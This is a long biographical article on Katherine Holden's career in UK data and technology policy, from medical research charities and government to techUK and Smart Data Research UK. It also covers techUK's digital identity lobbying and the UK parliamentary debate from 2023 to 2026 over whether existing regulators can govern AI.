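# Katherine Holden: career in UK technology policy and work at techUK

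## Career from medical research charities to Smart Data Research UK

Katherine Holden works on technology and data policy in the United Kingdom. They hold a senior post at Smart Data Research UK (SDR UK), a government-funded programme that gives researchers access to data collected by companies. Until about 2025 they worked at techUK, the UK's largest technology trade association, where they led work on data analytics, artificial intelligence and digital identity (ways to prove electronically who you are, or a fact such as your age). Before that, they worked in government, at an association of medical research charities and at a public funder of biology research.

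A trade association is a body that companies pay to join. Its staff follow the laws and policies that affect the industry, collect members' views and put those views to ministers, officials and regulators. Holden described techUK to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies (the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange) to start-ups. Around two-thirds of the members are small or medium-sized.

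Members steer the staff partly through elected committees. In April 2020 techUK (2020) announced a new Data Analytics and AI Leadership Committee, chaired by a Vodafone policy manager. Its members included Microsoft, DeepMind, IBM, Huawei, Visa and BAE Systems, as well as several law firms and some much smaller companies. The committee was to meet every quarter, set the direction of the work programme and act as a sounding board for techUK's replies to government consultations. The notice ends with an invitation to contact "Katherine", presumably Holden. For the 2024–2026 committee, techUK added the job of "issue filter", meaning that members help choose which questions the association takes up. A techUK official who speaks in public is therefore mostly reporting what companies want. Holden acknowledged this in passing at the Lords hearing, when they followed "we would say" with "that is,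 our members believe".

### Biology, public engagement and patient records

Almost all public information about Holden's earlier career comes from two short biographies, one from each of their last two employers. Neither gives dates for anything before 2018. The fuller account, Smart Data Research UK's *Katherine Holden*, goes backwards from techUK to university, so the rough order of the jobs is clear.

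Holden earned a BSc in biology at the University of Nottingham. Their career began in science communication and public engagement at the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the public body that funds much of the UK's non-medical life science. This work involves explaining publicly funded research to taxpayers and sometimes asking for their views.

Holden then moved to the Association of Medical Research Charities (AMRC), also a membership body, whose members are charities that fund research. In written evidence to Parliament, the AMRC said it had over 150 members, which had spent nearly £15 billion on UK research over ten years, from basic laboratory projects to clinical trials. Some of that research needs patient records, for instance to follow how people fare after a treatment, so the charities had a stake in a long argument about permission to use those records.

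An opt-in system lets researchers use only the records of patients who have agreed, while an opt-out system lets them use everyone's records except those of patients who have objected. The opt-out system gives researchers far more complete data, but it puts the burden of refusing on patients. Progress' *Private data for the public good*, a commentary written when AMRC had 127 members, explains why this caused trouble. People were uneasy that researchers could see their data by default, and some feared that the health service might sell private records to industry. The commentary blames that fear partly on alarmist press coverage.

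In September 2015 the Health Secretary asked Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, to propose security standards for the health and social care system and a new model of consent and opt-outs, according to slides from the National Data Guardian (2016). The National Data Guardian's office advises on the confidentiality of health and care information in England. The slides also include a principle from a 2013 review that the duty to share information can be as important as the duty to protect confidentiality. The National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) followed in July 2016, with a section on how to develop an opt-out.

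According to Smart Data Research UK, Holden led AMRC's policy work, argued for the importance of patient data to medical research, and contributed to "delivering models on patient consent and opt-outs". That phrase is close to the wording of Caldicott's commission, so Holden may have been at AMRC during the review, but without dates this is only a plausible guess. "Delivering" may also overstate the role, since a charity association can propose a model and lobby for it, but the model England adopted came from Caldicott's review and a direction from the Health Secretary.

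The national data opt-out began on 25 May 2018, the same month Holden started at techUK. It lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research or planning, with some exceptions. The government guidance *Approval standards and guidelines* gives the example of data that officials need to stop an infectious disease from spreading. Understanding Patient Data's *Your choices* adds that the opt-out is health department policy and not required by law, so a later government could change it fairly easily. Officials have reopened the subject, and in the National Data Guardian's *NDG annual report 2024-25* (2025), Caldicott's successor welcomes talks with the health department under the heading of opt-out reform.

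### Inside government

Holden then joined the civil service. Holden's techUK biography lists the post as policy adviser at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds websites and online services shared across government. The Smart Data Research UK page does not mention GDS. It describes Holden's work at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and co-ordinates other departments, as supporting the government's digital transformation. These were probably the same job, because GDS was part of the Cabinet Office at the time.

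In a January 2017 post on the Government Digital Service (GDS) blog, Anais Reding argued that digital transformation depends on making policy an integral part of the teams that deliver services, and vice versa. An online service for benefit claims, for example, has to follow rules written by a department, and if those rules make the service bad, developers alone cannot change them. In those years GDS was also running GOV.UK Verify, an early scheme for proving one's identity online, but neither biography connects it with Holden's later work on digital identity.

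Holden also worked in the Deputy Prime Minister's private office, where, according to Smart Data Research UK, they drove the government's digital portfolio. A private office is a small team of civil servants who decide which papers reach a minister, pass the minister's decisions on to departments and chase the results. Smart Data Research UK's account doesn't include the minister's name or a date, and the post doesn't appear in techUK's biography, so it is unclear whether Holden held it before, during or after the GDS job.

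### Titles and dates at techUK

The two employers agree on the outline of the career and part ways on several details.

| | Smart Data Research UK's biography | techUK's biography |
|---|---|---|
| BBSRC | First job, in science communication and engagement | Absent |
| AMRC | Led policy work; patient data, consent and opt-outs | Work on patient data |
| Government | Cabinet Office and the Deputy Prime Minister's private office | Policy adviser at GDS |
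| Time at techUK | Seven years, without dates | From May 2018 |
| Title at techUK | Associate Director for "Artificial Intelligence, Data Analytics and AI" | Associate Director |

The gaps are mostly there because each short biography was written for a particular audience. A technology trade association, unlike a research programme, has little reason to mention a first job in science communication.

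Sources conflict on Holden's job title at techUK. Smart Data Research UK lists Holden as Associate Director for the whole seven years, but in October 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee listed them as Head of Data Analytics, AI and Digital ID. UK Parliament's *techUK*, a list of positions held by people from the association, gives the latter title twice, once with "Digital ID" and once with "Digital Identity". Most likely, techUK promoted Holden some time after October 2023 and the later biography applied the final title to the entire period.

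That biography also contains what looks like a plain slip. "AI" appears twice in the title, once in full and once abbreviated, and digital identity is missing. Yet the very next sentence credits Holden with shaping the government's strategies on AI and digital identity. One of the two AIs was surely meant to be digital identity. (The credit itself is generous. Ministers and officials write government strategies, and techUK is one of many bodies that try to influence them.)

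A second techUK page confirms the May 2018 start date. It lists Holden as the programme's current lead and also lists a colleague, Usman Ikhlaq, who joined in January 2024, so Holden was still in the post then. Neither employer gives a leaving date. Seven years from May 2018 would put the departure at about mid-2025, allowing for rounding, and by 4 November 2025 Holden was appearing in public for SDR UK.

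### Smart Data Research UK

SDR UK launched in 2024. It deals with the data people generate when they shop online, use social media, look up directions, wear a fitness tracker or swipe a loyalty card. Farrow, Ridpath and colleagues (2025) call this "smart data" in *SDR UK Public Dialogue Report 2025*, but warn that elsewhere the term means only the secure transfer of a customer's data to another provider at the customer's request, as in open banking. The government funds SDR UK through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and the Economic and Social Research Council runs it. BBSRC, where Holden started, is also part of UK Research and Innovation.

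SDR UK's data services do the practical work. Each one works with the companies or individuals who hold a certain kind of data, removes identifying details, and lets researchers analyse the data on a secure platform. By April 2026 there were six, covering finance, geography, health and place, energy, satellite images and data that people donate themselves. Smart Data Research UK's *Unlocking the power of smart data* (2026) reports an investment of £30 million and over 180 available datasets. These include records on more than 15 million UK properties and de-identified banking data from 5.3 million customers. The programme also presents its data as material for training and evaluating AI systems, the part of its work closest to Holden's earlier brief.

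About nine million people in the UK are thought to live in fuel poverty, and existing measures probably miss many more. In one project, Smart Data Research UK (SDR UK) is joining smart meter readings to anonymised financial data so that researchers can see which neighbourhoods have both high energy costs and financial stress. Neither source could show this alone, since a household that uses little energy may be thrifty, away or cold. SDR UK scheduled a launch event for a new fuel poverty dataset on 16 November 2026.

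Smart data research raises a similar permission problem to the one from Holden's time at AMRC. Most people whose bank or meter data end up in such a dataset never thought about research when they opened the account. SDR UK commissioned a public dialogue on this, in which 72 people in five places around the UK spent 16.5 hours in workshops in September and October 2024. Farrow and colleagues found that participants knew little about this research at first and were quite suspicious of it, especially of the companies' motives. They grew more comfortable as they learned about the safeguards, and by the end several accepted that too many restrictions could mean "missed opportunities", which is much the same case that medical charities had made for patient records.

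The finding deserves some caution, because the organisers supplied the information that changed people's minds, and 72 participants cannot represent the whole public. Holden does not appear among the SDR UK staff in the report's credits. Teodora Kaneva, not Holden, held techUK's seat on the group that oversaw the exercise.

The job title in the heading of Holden's SDR UK staff page is "Head of Policy and Research", but in the first line beneath it the title is "Head of Strategy, Policy and Partnerships". One of the two may be out of date. Neither comes with a list of duties, though the programme's plans suggest what they might be. In its next phase, Smart Data Research UK wants more researchers to use the data, and it wants partnerships with policymakers and industry. Holden has spent seven years working between technology companies and Whitehall, so they would be an obvious person to work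 on the partnerships.

Holden's known public appearance in the role fits that reading. At Evidence Week, an annual event, the charity Sense about Science brings researchers and members of the public together with MPs. For the 2025 edition, SDR UK's Financial Data Service prepared an online training session for 3 November on spotting financial hardship early. Smart Data Research UK's *SDR UK at Evidence Week 2025* (2025) described tools meant to give a near real-time picture of economic wellbeing in each constituency, using bank account data. The next day the team showed the work to MPs, peers and parliamentary staff in Westminster. That afternoon Smart Data Research UK (2025) posted reflections from Magdalena Getler of the Financial Data Service and "our Katherine Holden", and described the week as a chance to demonstrate what smart data can do for policymaking.

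## The techUK programme on data, AI and digital identity

Holden's programme at techUK was part of a larger technology and innovation team led by Sue Daley. Daley had joined from the security company Symantec in January 2015 and also oversaw work on cloud computing, data protection and digital ethics. She co-chaired the government's National Data Strategy Forum, so techUK took part directly in some official discussions.

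Programme managers did the more specialised work. A techUK staff page from Holden's time there lists Usman Ikhlaq, who helped members adopt AI, and Tess Buckley, a former AI ethics analyst who handled digital ethics and AI safety. Elis Thomas, who joined in December 2023, covered AI, semiconductors and digital identity. The page doesn't show who reported to whom. Buckley may have worked alongside Holden rather than for them, since techUK treated digital ethics as a separate programme.

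### From working group to Parliament

A techUK position is easiest to trace from start to finish on digital identity. Companies in the field raise problems in the members-only Digital Identity Working Group, and officials attend some of its meetings. While the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) was drafting the trust framework, the government's rules for companies that provide digital identity services, techUK passed on members' comments on issues such as inclusion and liability. techUK's *Digital Identity Programme* lists this among its achievements for 2021.

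In June 2022 techUK published a report with ten recommendations. In the press release, techUK (2022) quoted Iain McCallum, then its digital identity manager, and Joseph Spear of mVine, who chaired the working group. On 14 May 2025 techUK and other industry bodies held an event with the two government offices responsible for digital identity, where the Secretary of State promised private companies a strong role. Parliamentary committees also call techUK staff as witnesses, as the Lords did with Holden in 2023.

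techUK's *How Digital ID can make Public Services more efficient, secure and trusted* puts the number of identity-related organisations in its membership at over 75. A company that sells identity checks has far more reason to attend a techUK group on digital identity than one that occasionally buys them, so the group's view at the first stage is likely to lean towards the sellers.

techUK usually signals whose view it is giving. For its 2025 digital identity campaign week, techUK (2025) warned that the articles represented the companies that wrote them and not necessarily techUK. Its chief executive, Julian David, made the organisation a believer in its own right, writing in Computer Weekly's *Is digital ID still the missing link for the UK's digital economy?* that "TechUK and its members firmly believe" in a secure and flexible system. Holden's "our members believe" at the Lords hearing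 was more careful. Their evidence there is therefore a good guide to what technology companies wanted and a poor one to what Holden personally thought.

An elected committee had a bigger role in techUK's work on AI. In October 2024, techUK announced the AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee for 2024–2026, chaired by Arnav Joshi, a technology lawyer then at Clifford Chance (techUK, 2024). techUK asked the committee to lead policy responses and advise government directly, a wider role than the 2020 committee had.

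Most of techUK's other AI work in 2024 aimed to get organisations to use the technology. According to techUK, it set up an AI Adoption Working Group and launched the AI Adoption Hub, a collection of material from techUK and its members. It also ran an AI campaign week on 9–13 September and gathered case studies of organisations that were building AI models for clients or using AI in their own operations. Such case studies are useful for ideas, but they can't show how often adoption succeeds because companies rarely volunteer their failures.

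Holden is named on only some of this work. techUK listed Holden and Ikhlaq as the contacts for the AI Adoption Hub. Holden's link to the 2024 committee, the campaign week and the two working groups is indirect, through leading the programme that included them. The link to the 2022 report is less certain, because Holden's title included digital identity by October 2023, but it isn't clear that it did in June 2022, when McCallum spoke for the report.

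### The case for a market

A digital identity lets people prove one fact about themselves without showing a document that reveals others. A provider first checks who someone is, for instance against a passport. It can then confirm the fact to a shop, bank or employer that needs it.

In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Laura Foster, another associate director at techUK, gives the example of someone who shows a driving licence to buy wine. The licence also shows their address and date of birth, although the shop only needs to know that they are over 18. Foster's digital alternative still gave the shop the buyer's name. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether the shop needed the name. Edgar Whitley, who studies identity systems at the London School of Economics, agreed that it did not, as long as something tied the phone to the person holding it.

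The government's first attempt to run a digital identity service itself, GOV.UK Verify, had reportedly cost more than £220 million when ministers confirmed in 2021 that they would replace it. The replacement was One Login, a single way to sign in to government services. techUK wanted the government to write the rules and companies to compete under them. techUK's *Unlocking UK Digital Identity in 2022* (2022) argued that people should be able to use the same digital identity with a bank as with a government department, and that this required a working market with real competition for public sector business.

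techUK objected to One Login partly because of its cost. The Government Digital Service had a reported budget of around £400 million and was building most of the system itself, while techUK thought existing private products could do the job for a fraction of that. techUK's members also feared that departments would refuse identities from companies certified under the government's own rules, which would close off a large part of the market.

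The report's evidence of public demand gives little support to the case for private digital identity services. techUK cited the 28 million people registered with NHS Login, a public service that grew during a pandemic. This suggests that people will use a digital identity from an institution they trust, which supports a state-run service equally well.

A market of identity providers also creates some of the inconvenience that digital identity is meant to remove. Whitley described an extreme case in which a freelancer works for 49 companies, each with a different identity provider, and has to prove their right to work 49 times, then once more for the tax office. techUK's answer, one of its ten recommendations, was interoperability, meaning that one organisation accepts an identity issued by another.

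Three of the ten were about speed. techUK wanted a timetable for getting the trust framework fully running in the first half of 2023, legislation in the 2022–23 session of Parliament, and a joint working group of officials and companies to speed up the work.

Two proposals concerned oversight. A permanent body, shared between government and industry, would own the framework and certify companies against it, and the government would plan for a separate, independent regulator by the end of 2023. The regulator was important because a governing body that includes the industry it certifies has an obvious conflict of interest.

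Another three recommendations concerned the government's role as a customer and competitor. techUK asked it to make public and private identities interoperable, open the building of One Login to competition, and let certified companies check people's details against official records. The remaining two were for clearer data protection rules and a plan to build public confidence.

### The trust framework becomes law

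From April 2022, companies certified under the framework could carry out digital checks on people's right to work or rent and on their criminal records. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent in June 2025, and the framework became statutory that December, according to the *Digital Identity Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The legislation came about two years later than techUK had asked. By then, DSIT had taken over responsibility for digital identity from DCMS.

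techUK got part of what it wanted. The Act opened an "information gateway" through which certified companies can check details against government records. But the framework stayed with an office inside DSIT, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, and the shared governing body never replaced it. It's hard to say how much of the Act is techUK's doing. The government's plans of March 2022 matched several of its earlier requests, but they also followed a public consultation in which techUK was one voice among many.

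By this time there was a sizeable industry to regulate. DSIT estimates that 275 firms provided digital identity products in the UK, with revenue of about £2.03 billion in 2024–25. They employed about 9,600 people, 6% fewer than a year earlier. Foster gave MPs a more favourable account, citing over 11,000 jobs and a "£2 billion impact" on the economy. The £2 billion matches the sector's revenue, but its value added, the usual measure of an industry's economic contribution, was only about half that.

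### Privacy, exclusion and the national scheme

For a while, the government's own plans looked as if they might matter more than the new law. In January 2025 ministers announced the GOV.UK Wallet, an app for official documents such as driving licences. techUK's *Digital ID in the UK* (2025) warned of a "de facto monopoly" if private providers did not get new opportunities, and asked for a ten-year strategy with adoption targets. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government went much further and announced a national digital ID, which techUK (2025) told members would become mandatory for right-to-work checks by the end of the Parliament.

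Foster gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee two months later, after Holden had left. Three civil liberties groups gave evidence in the same session. They argued mainly against the compulsory state scheme, though several of their arguments also apply to private services.

One was exclusion. Migrants already had to prove their status online, and James Baker of the Open Rights Group said some had lost job opportunities because they could not get the code that employers ask for. Whitley cited an estimate that almost 6 million people in the UK struggle to prove their identity.

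Another concern was function creep, where a system gains uses nobody agreed to at the start. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch pointed out that the wartime identity card was at first a tool for rationing but had spread to 39 government agencies before its abolition. Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty worried about officials linking health, education and welfare records to build an intimate picture of someone's life.

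Whitley's concern was more technical and, I think, harder to answer. The government's proposal would have used right-to-work checks to gather intelligence on employers, which implies keeping a record of each check. Once a system can record those checks, it can also record checks on people buying alcohol or cigarettes, and a later government could switch that on.

Foster replied that good design could prevent most of this. techUK advised against a central database and favoured keeping data in many separate places. Foster described double-blind data sharing, in which a third party stands between the state and the shop, so the government issues the driving licence but does not learn that its holder used it to buy wine. People could see where they had used their identity and ask companies to delete the data. For those without documents, Foster suggested vouching, in which someone else confirms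 who they are.

This is a decent answer to the fear of state surveillance. It is also convenient for techUK's members, who would be the third parties, and it shifts some of the trust people must place in the government to them. When Chris Murray, an MP on the committee, said people would have to trust the government not to store their data, Whitley added "or the private sector provider". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, refused to accept that the trust framework was best practice, because it fell short of European standards. Foster conceded that the framework did not yet align with those standards but argued for improving it instead of scrapping it.

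The campaigners' positions were not far from what techUK was proposing. Baker could accept a government credential in an open-source wallet, with no central system behind it, and Carlo's starting point was that any scheme should be optional.

### Digital identity after July 2026

The national scheme lasted less than a year. The government dropped the compulsory element in January 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, and in July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abandoned the rest. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and nearly 3 million signatures on a petition against it. Big Brother Watch claimed a victory for campaigning. Burnham explained the decision as "reprioritisation" towards the cost of living, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital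 ID* (2026), so it did not settle the argument about privacy.

Employers still have to check that new staff may work in the UK, and private identity services still operate. Payment Expert (2026) counted more than 45 certified providers in July. It also reported that the Treasury had confirmed in February that banks and others could use them for the identity checks that money-laundering rules require. The result is much closer to the market techUK described in 2022 than to Starmer's plan, although it came about partly because a rival scheme collapsed.

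Public support for digital identity remains modest. In DSIT's November 2025 survey of 5,658 people, 77% had used a digital identity service, but only 43% felt positive about how digital identity was developing. When proving their age in a bar or cinema, 41% preferred to use a physical document and 23% a digital one.

Matching people to their records is also a problem. In *Managing digital identity* (2026), published in September after the national scheme had ended, the National Audit Office found a solid base of law and standards but inconsistency between departments, largely because of old data and systems. One service identifies a person by their National Insurance number and another by their NHS number, so proving who someone is does not by itself find their file. Competition between identity providers makes this somewhat harder, as Whitley had told MPs, because each department must recognise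 the same person arriving through different providers.

Mahlet Zimeta, previously head of public policy at the Open Data Institute, held a nearly identical brief to Holden's at techUK. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Mahlet Zimeta* lists the post as Head of AI, Data & Digital Identity, with a team that also covered AI safety and digital ethics. The profile is undated, so the two may have overlapped. Zimeta can't have stayed long after Holden left in about mid-2025, because Which?'s *Dr Mahlet ("Milly") Zimeta* shows Zimeta working for the consumer organisation from 8 September that year.

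techUK has since divided the job. In techUK's *Our Team*, a staff list from August 2026 or later, Max Elphick is Head of Digital Identity and Kir Nuthi is Head of AI and Data Policy. Ikhlaq still runs the work on AI adoption, and Daley is still the director.

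## Whether existing regulators can govern AI

techUK pressed ministers to pass a law on digital identity, but Holden told two parliamentary committees in 2023 that the government could manage without one on AI for now, provided that existing regulators got enough money, staff and co-ordination. Successive governments have gone without an AI law but have struggled to give regulators that support.

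The plan under discussion became the AI White Paper of March 2023. The government asked existing regulators in fields such as finance, medicines and communications to apply five principles to AI, rather than creating a new AI regulator. Systems should be safe, secure and robust. Organisations should be open about their use of AI and able to explain its decisions to an appropriate degree. They should treat people fairly, make clear who is accountable, and give those affected a way to contest a harmful decision. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them later. The government also promised a central team to support the regulators, watch for new risks and keep the arrangement consistent.

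### The case for starting without a law

Holden first argued for relying on existing regulators in evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023, at the opening session of its inquiry into AI governance. The White Paper was not published until two months later, so she was defending an earlier outline. She appeared by video link alongside Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare AI company Jiva.ai. She gave two main reasons for her position.

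One argument for relying on existing regulators was their knowledge of how companies in their sectors use AI, what can go wrong and which rules already apply. This makes them well placed to see what is missing. Patel gave an example of how specific that knowledge has to be. A program seemed to detect breast cancer in MRI scans with great accuracy, until an analysis showed that it was relying on one corner of the image, where the result was already written. A regulator used to judging clinical trials has a reasonable chance of catching this. A new body covering every use of AI would have to hire or borrow the same people.

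The other reason was speed. An AI law would have to go through Parliament, whereas officials could convene the regulators as soon as the White Paper was out. "We can start tomorrow", Holden said. Meetings and guidance could start that quickly, but measures that needed powers a regulator did not have were less likely to. This became the main disagreement when Holden appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October.

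### What the regulators would need

Holden's support for the White Paper was conditional, first, on regulators having enough money and expertise. Holden put the number of UK regulators at more than 95. A few, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, were well advanced on AI, while others had not thought about it at all. Patel had told MPs that the medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, had the right expertise but too few people, and suggested that it draw on universities instead of growing to a staff of 1,000.

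Holden also wanted a map of the existing rules to show where guidance and standards overlapped and where gaps needed filling. Small companies in particular struggled with these overlaps and gaps. In January Holden was happy for a body such as the government's Office for AI to oversee this work and bring the right regulators together, giving live facial recognition as an example.

By October they had added a request for one definition of high-risk AI. Without it, a company selling the same product to banks and hospitals might face heavy testing from one regulator and almost none from the other. Holden said the central function's most urgent work was to provide this common framework and help in applying the five principles.

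Another of the conditions was AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show that they meet stated requirements. Florian Ostmann, who led work on AI governance at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the Lords that regulators would have less checking to do themselves if they could rely on a certificate. They still need enough expertise to judge whether a certificate is reliable, so an assurance market reduces but does not remove the need for skilled regulators.

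Finally, techUK wanted the central function to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament. Companies deciding whether to invest in the UK wanted some assurance that the function's work would survive a reshuffle or an election. Ostmann, whose institute had interviewed regulators, said they wanted independence too.

This last condition was hard to reconcile with the argument about speed. When Baroness Featherstone asked about trade-offs, Holden accepted that an independent body would need more resources, and parliamentary time to put it on a statutory footing. Regulators could start without a new law, but the co-ordinator, which Holden considered key to the approach, would eventually need one.

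### The developer at the top of the chain

Michael Birtwistle, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, agreed that regulating AI close to where people use it had advantages. But it placed heavy demands on regulators, and the institute's research suggested that the UK did not yet have what it needed to meet them. Foundation models made this harder because a small number of companies, probably based abroad, would make decisions that affected products in every sector, while most UK regulators could regulate only the companies using the models.

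Birtwistle illustrated this with a hypothetical diagnostic product built on a foundation model that works less well for some ethnic groups than for others. The MHRA regulates the product and is one of the few regulators that can look up the supply chain as far as the foundation model. It can tell the developer that the model must not discriminate when used in medical devices, but it has no authority over other uses. The developer can therefore correct the medical version and leave the model unchanged for everyone else.

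If a recruitment firm uses the same model to sort job applications, the flaw may carry over and affect who gets an interview. The UK has no recruitment regulator to make the same demand as the MHRA. Equality and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect that software was involved before using them to challenge the decision.

A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on the model is regulated by the FCA. However, Ostmann explained that the FCA's powers usually cover a defined set of companies, which would include the bank but often not the developer. The bank is responsible for its chatbot, yet it may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model or what data it used. One fault in the model has become three separate problems, and no regulator can order the developer to fix it for everyone.

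Birtwistle also pointed to gaps in the public sector. No regulator was in place to apply the principles to central government's administration of benefits and tax. Regulators lacked the power to close some gaps. The law licenses human drivers, for example, so it needs rewriting to cover self-driving cars.

Holden replied that many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, even if they lacked the capacity to use them. Holden cited the ICO, which had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its AI chatbot. The example was awkward for Holden's argument because the chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, and the notice went to Snap, the company using the model. Birtwistle had said most regulators' powers extended no further than such companies. Birtwistle thought Holden's description was true of perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones,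 and that dozens of others lacked such powers.

Holden wanted an in-depth review of which risks were new and whether existing rules covered them before regulators were given more powers. When Baroness Harding asked whether each regulator should do its own review, Holden said it probably needed to happen centrally, and that the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team studying the most advanced models, could play a large part. Asking for a review was reasonable less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, when a rushed law might easily have targeted the wrong thing. But waiting was also risky. Birtwistle warned that a technology is much harder to regulate once people and businesses depend on it, and that even a bill published the next day would take months or years to come into force.

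Holden suggested that the central function could work out where in the supply chain a problem lay and which regulator should handle it. Better assurance would help locate faults sooner. These measures can resolve uncertainty about which regulator should act, but only if one of them has the authority to do so.

### Ostmann's middle course

Ostmann broadly supported the White Paper and shared Birtwistle's concern about developers. He saw the choice as one between existing regulators and new ones. The existing ones already included some that work across the economy, such as the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority. These could regulate developers, but only within their own remits. For example, the ICO can investigate how a developer handles personal data, but not every other harm its model might cause.

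On this account, most regulators' problem was a lack of information. Many of their rules concern results, such as whether a customer has been misled, rather than the technology involved. To enforce such rules on AI, a regulator may need to know how a model works, and the developer may be the only one who can explain it. Regulators also found it hard to share the results of investigations with each other, which Ostmann thought legislation could fix fairly easily.

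Ostmann also raised a proposal that developers register large language models in a central database, perhaps run by the government, and report on their capabilities and on incidents. With a shared framework, 95 regulators would not each have to approach the same company with different questions. Holden said they agreed completely about the importance of registries, auditing, standards and assurance. She and Birtwistle differed mainly on whether someone should be able to make a developer change a model, and how soon.

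A register would have left that question open. The MHRA and the FCA would both have learned of the same flaw, which is better than neither knowing, but neither would have gained wider powers to correct it. A register also would have done little about misuse by someone at home with a freely available model, which Ostmann noted was largely beyond the reach of regulators who oversee organisations.

### Ten million pounds and no bill

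The Commons committee published an interim report on 31 August 2023. *AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, describes recommendations on twelve challenges, including bias, privacy and liability. The MPs also urged the government to introduce a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which was not what Holden had advised. In its November reply, the government promised a central function to monitor AI risks, but it did not introduce the bill.

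The Lords committee's February 2024 report was closer to Ostmann's position. Peers backed the White Paper's general approach, complained that the central function was taking too long, and asked for standard powers for the main regulators to gather information about AI. Both committees heard from many other witnesses, so it's hard to say how much difference Holden made.

Later that month the government responded to the White Paper consultation. It kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, and offered those regulators £10 million to build their skills and tools. It accepted that developers of the most capable models would probably need binding rules in time, but would not legislate yet.

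The sum looks small compared with what the witnesses had said was needed. Birtwistle had told the Lords that regulators of industries such as aviation, medicines and food had budgets of roughly tens of millions of pounds a year, and that this was the right scale for planning AI regulation. When asked for a figure, Holden accepted that rough range. Divided equally among 95 regulators, £10 million comes to about £105,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year.

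Labour won the general election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise in the King's Speech. The government had still not passed such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

### Parliament's verdict in 2026

By then another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a conclusion much like Birtwistle's. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee's MPs and peers objected that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, which often had fewer resources and were not best placed to spot the risks.

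The committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block unsafe ones. That is too sweeping for medical devices, which do need approval, but Birtwistle had described the same gap for general-purpose models three years earlier.

The committee called for an AI bill and a single statutory oversight body. Rijo (2026) describes the proposal in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for and prevent harm from high-risk systems, with duties that depended on its role and the seriousness of the risk. The riskiest systems would need approval before release, and some uses would be banned. The act would contain broad principles, with the details in codes of practice that are quicker to update.

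That last feature partly addresses Holden's worry that an AI law would soon be out of date. The proposed body resembles the independent central function that techUK had wanted, but it would also have powers to enforce rules against developers.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked at the most advanced models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, has no legal right to see them before release. Developers do not have to report incidents, and the government has no power to stop an unsafe release.

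The same MPs pointed out that US and Chinese firms make most of the leading models. This also complicates Birtwistle's remedy, since a duty on developers depends on the UK's ability to enforce it abroad. The UK could require developers to comply before they sell there, but that would do little about models that anyone can download and run.

### How Holden's conditions fared

Together, the 2026 inquiries suggest that ministers had not fully met any of Holden's five conditions. There was some progress on funding. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This should strengthen the AI Security Institute, but it isn't the funding for sector regulators that Holden had asked for.

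AI assurance had also made some progress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought the UK could become a world leader in exporting it, but listed the absence of independent checks on developers' safety claims as one of ten gaps. Holden had wanted an effective assurance market, which is difficult to build while the largest developers can decline to buy assurance.

The mapping of gaps and overlaps is harder to judge. Officials may have done some of it, but the human rights committee still found the rules fragmented and hard to navigate, with gaps that left some people unable to get redress. There was also no common definition of high risk. The committee wanted a new law to sort AI systems by risk, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first.

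Ministers never made the central function independent. Officials had begun to set up its risk-monitoring team inside DSIT, and the human rights committee reported in 2026 that no single body co-ordinated the regulation of AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which Holden had hoped would review the new risks, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. A new department covering business, science and trade has since replaced DSIT. Holden had told peers that "anything could happen" at an election, and the peers' case for a body that could outlast ministers looks stronger now.

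So the UK never really tried the system Holden described. The failings that MPs and peers found in 2026 arose partly because regulators lacked enough money or co-ordination, so they are weak evidence of how well-funded regulators would have done. The gap over developers is different, because more staff at the FCA would not extend its powers to a company outside its remit.

### The law in December 2026

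The UK still has no general AI law, and the government relies on existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and stressed these regulators' continuing role. Companies that use AI must still follow data protection, equality and consumer law, and the rules of their own sector.

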